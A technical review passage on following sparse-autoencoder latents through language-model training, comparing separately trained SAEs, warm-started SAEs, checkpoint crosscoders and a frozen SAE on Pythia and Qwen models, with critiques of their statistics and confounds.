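Seed variation also affects comparisons of how fast latents change. Stecher and colleagues report that latents were born, died and reorganised about 40 times as fast per training step in the first 1% of training as afterwards. But seed variation produces false births in each comparison, however many steps separate the checkpoints. Steps 1,000 and 10,000 are nine times as far apart as steps 0 and 1,000, so the same number of false births would give a rate nine times lower. Seed variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the number of births also fell between these two comparisons in Pythia-160M, from 1.29 million to 154,000, counting every token on which a newborn latent fired.

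#### A layer that lost its latents

In the last layer studied in Pythia-160M, most of the active latents died while the model's predictions continued to improve. The number that fired often enough to count fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The variance of the residual stream at that layer had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the SAE no longer described it well. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average.

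Stecher and colleagues trained a new SAE for this layer on ten times as much data, but it had only 38 such latents, compared with 37 before, so the activations had really changed. But hundreds of latents disappeared because the dictionary could no longer divide the activations into sparse parts, so their loss isn't evidence that the model forgot hundreds of features. None of the 51 long-lived latents came from this layer.

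### Do long-lived latents matter more?

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the long-lived latents are especially important by removing all of them from all four layers at once. They compared the resulting increase in loss with the increases from removing two other groups of similar size. The first group was short-lived latents from the same layers that, like the long-lived ones, contained the firings of many other latents. The second was "leaves", latents that fired about as often as the long-lived ones but contained no other latent's firings. The researchers expected leaves to matter little. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

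| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Short-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for long-lived and short-lived latents overlap substantially. That doesn't rule out a real difference, especially if both groups were tested on the same text. An interval for the difference itself would resolve this, but the paper reports only the estimated difference, 0.33.

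The larger model gives much clearer evidence that long-lived latents matter more. However, removing the leaves harmed the model more than removing the short-lived latents, even though the leaves were meant to be a near-zero baseline. Containing many other latents is therefore not a reliable sign of importance. The leaves are also the only comparison group explicitly matched for how often they fire, so the comparison with them, 0.52 against 0.24, is probably fairer.

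The result for Pythia-160M depends heavily on latents that are hard to interpret. A language model labeled each long-lived latent and rated its confidence in the label. Removing the 19 latents with low-confidence labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats, almost exactly as much as removing all 51. Many of these 19 respond to garbled characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and discourse markers, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17.

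Stecher and colleagues maintain that their result holds without the low-confidence group, though the measured importance depends on that group. The increase in loss for the group is uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55 nats, so a few passages may account for much of it. About a third of the long-lived latents were also weakly active at step 0, before any training. Some may therefore track token identity, which even a random network preserves.

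### Predicting which latents will last

Stecher and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to predict from step 1,000 which latents would become long-lived. It used six properties, including how broadly a latent fires and how many others it contains. The predictor had an AUC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen future long-lived latent above a randomly chosen other latent four times out of five.

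This is less useful than it sounds, because only 37 of the 3,198 latents in Pythia-160M later became long-lived. The predictor's 37 top-ranked latents included only 4 of them. That is 9.3 times the rate expected by chance, but the predictor still missed 33 and wrongly flagged 33 others. Even its top 370 included only about 17 of the 37.

The strongest predictor was a measure of how broadly a latent fires. Latents that fire often are also more likely to recur in independently trained SAEs of a finished model, so the predictor may partly identify latents that are easy to match, whatever happens to them during the model's training. Testing it on latents that recur across seeds at step 1,000 would help separate ease of matching from the effects of training.

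### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Several methods avoid matching separate SAEs by keeping some part of the dictionary the same across checkpoints. They differ in what they keep the same:

| Method | Kept across checkpoints | Free to change | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-started SAEs | Each latent's number | Firing pattern and direction | A latent changes its role but keeps its number |
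| Crosscoder | Shared firing pattern | Direction and strength | A feature whose firing changes splits into several latents |
| Fixed SAE | Encoder and decoder | Activations | A rotated feature seems to weaken |

#### Warm-started SAEs

Xu and colleagues start each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE and train it briefly on the new activations. For Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and later ones on only 5 or 15 million. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so the index identifies it across checkpoints without any matching.

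This works best if activations change only slightly between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step changes them little when the learning rate is small, but successive SAEs can be thousands of steps apart, and a latent can take on a new role in that time. For example, latent 20242 initially fired on "firm" in any sense, such as "a firm threat" and "the US firm". By the end, the examples that activated it most strongly all referred to companies. The method doesn't include a definition for deciding whether this is one latent that became narrower or a new one with the old number.

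Warm starts can also make latents look too stable, because a short training run may leave old directions largely in place. Du, Tang and colleagues argue in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) that inherited dictionaries are poorly suited to detecting new features. Xu and colleagues checked whether the order of training affected their results by starting from the final SAE and working backwards, and found similar overall trends. This is evidence against an order effect, but it doesn't rule out that warm starts exaggerate stability, because latents inherit their weights in both directions.

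Xu and colleagues also used a measure that hardly depends on following latents across checkpoints. They took the 25 tokens that most strongly activate a latent at the end of training and measured how similar the model's activation vectors on those tokens were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with random tokens. The similarity was high from the start for latents that respond to one specific token, but generally rose gradually for latents that respond to broader concepts. Because they chose the tokens using the final latents, the measure can miss features that disappeared before the end of training.

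#### Checkpoint crosscoders

The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues take the activations from all 32 checkpoints at once. They work like crosscoders for layers, except that each latent has a separate decoder direction d_i^θ for each checkpoint θ:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W_{enc}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=b_{dec}^{\theta}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\theta}$$

Here a^θ(x) is the model's activation vector on token x at checkpoint θ. The length of the decoder vector d_i^θ indicates how strongly the latent is present at that checkpoint. If the length is close to zero at early checkpoints and then grows, the latent has emerged. Ge and colleagues checked this measure by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when latents fire. Probe error tended to be smaller when the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.867.

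Most latents that emerged during training appeared from around step 1,000 onward and then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, a latent that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 66% of the checkpoints. Most of these latents therefore seem to have lasted for nearly all the remaining training.

The separately trained SAEs gave a very different result. If the quarter of latents that fire most broadly survived best, even the higher survival figures from Stecher and colleagues imply that at most about a third of latents lasted from step 1,000 to the end of Pythia-160M's training. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods. A lineage can end by chance when SAEs are trained separately, whereas a crosscoder saves capacity by using one latent for as many checkpoints as possible.

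The crosscoder can't show whether firing patterns settle before directions, because it gives each latent one firing pattern for all checkpoints. A feature whose firing changes during training may therefore need several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long passages with repeated text, each present during a different period of training. They searched crosscoders of different widths for similar latents and found three in the smallest, with 6,144 latents, and eight in the largest, with 98,304. They describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often. But because of it, the birth of a latent in a crosscoder can also reflect a change in how the dictionary divides one concept.

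Including many checkpoints is expensive, since each needs its own encoder and decoder. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compared only two or three at a time, choosing points where the model's accuracy or activations changed sharply. They also measured what latents do in the model and not only how long their decoder vectors are. They estimated how much removing a latent would hurt the model's choice of the correct verb form at each checkpoint, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

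$$\text{RelIE}_c=\frac{|IE_c|}{\sum_{c'}|IE_{c'}|}$$

IE_c is the estimated effect at checkpoint c. For a latent in Pythia-1B that detects plural nouns for people, the shares were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, so its effect was largest at the middle checkpoint.

The shares ignore whether an effect is helpful or harmful. If a latent helped the model by 0.2 at one checkpoint and harmed it by 0.2 at another, both shares would be 0.5, as if its role had stayed the same. The comparison would also miss a latent that emerged and disappeared between the chosen checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues found that crosscoders had more dead latents and somewhat worse reconstructions when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

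#### A fixed SAE

Du and colleagues used SAEs to study reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers earn rewards that guide further training. For each layer studied, they trained one SAE on pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its later checkpoints, then froze it. A latent's drift is the change in its average activation from the first checkpoint to the last.

Across 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics, the drift was small and concentrated in about ten latents. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The latents that became more active mostly responded to formatting and solution structure, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical notation. Adding their directions to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers also had to be in the required format, while reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5%. Accuracy without the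 format requirement changed much less. The latents found by tracking drift can therefore reproduce much of the measured improvement, most of which came from formatting.

A frozen SAE can't follow a feature whose direction changes. As the feature turned, the latent would weaken and might stop firing, even if the feature stayed just as strong. Using a frozen SAE is a reasonable risk when training changes the model little, as seems to be the case here. It would be a poor choice for early pretraining, where the Pythia crosscoders showed feature directions turning by nearly 90 degrees.

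With pooling, the SAE can learn features that appear only during reinforcement learning, which an SAE trained on the original model alone would miss. However, a feature that emerged only at the last of 13 equally represented checkpoints would occur in at most 8% of the training data, and the SAE might not learn a latent for it. Average activation can also hide a change in firing. If a latent fired on half as many examples but twice as strongly, its drift would be zero. Du and colleagues therefore also tracked how often each latent fired, but that wouldn't reveal a latent that fired equally often on different examples. Correlating the latent's activations on the same examples at both checkpoints would reveal this change.
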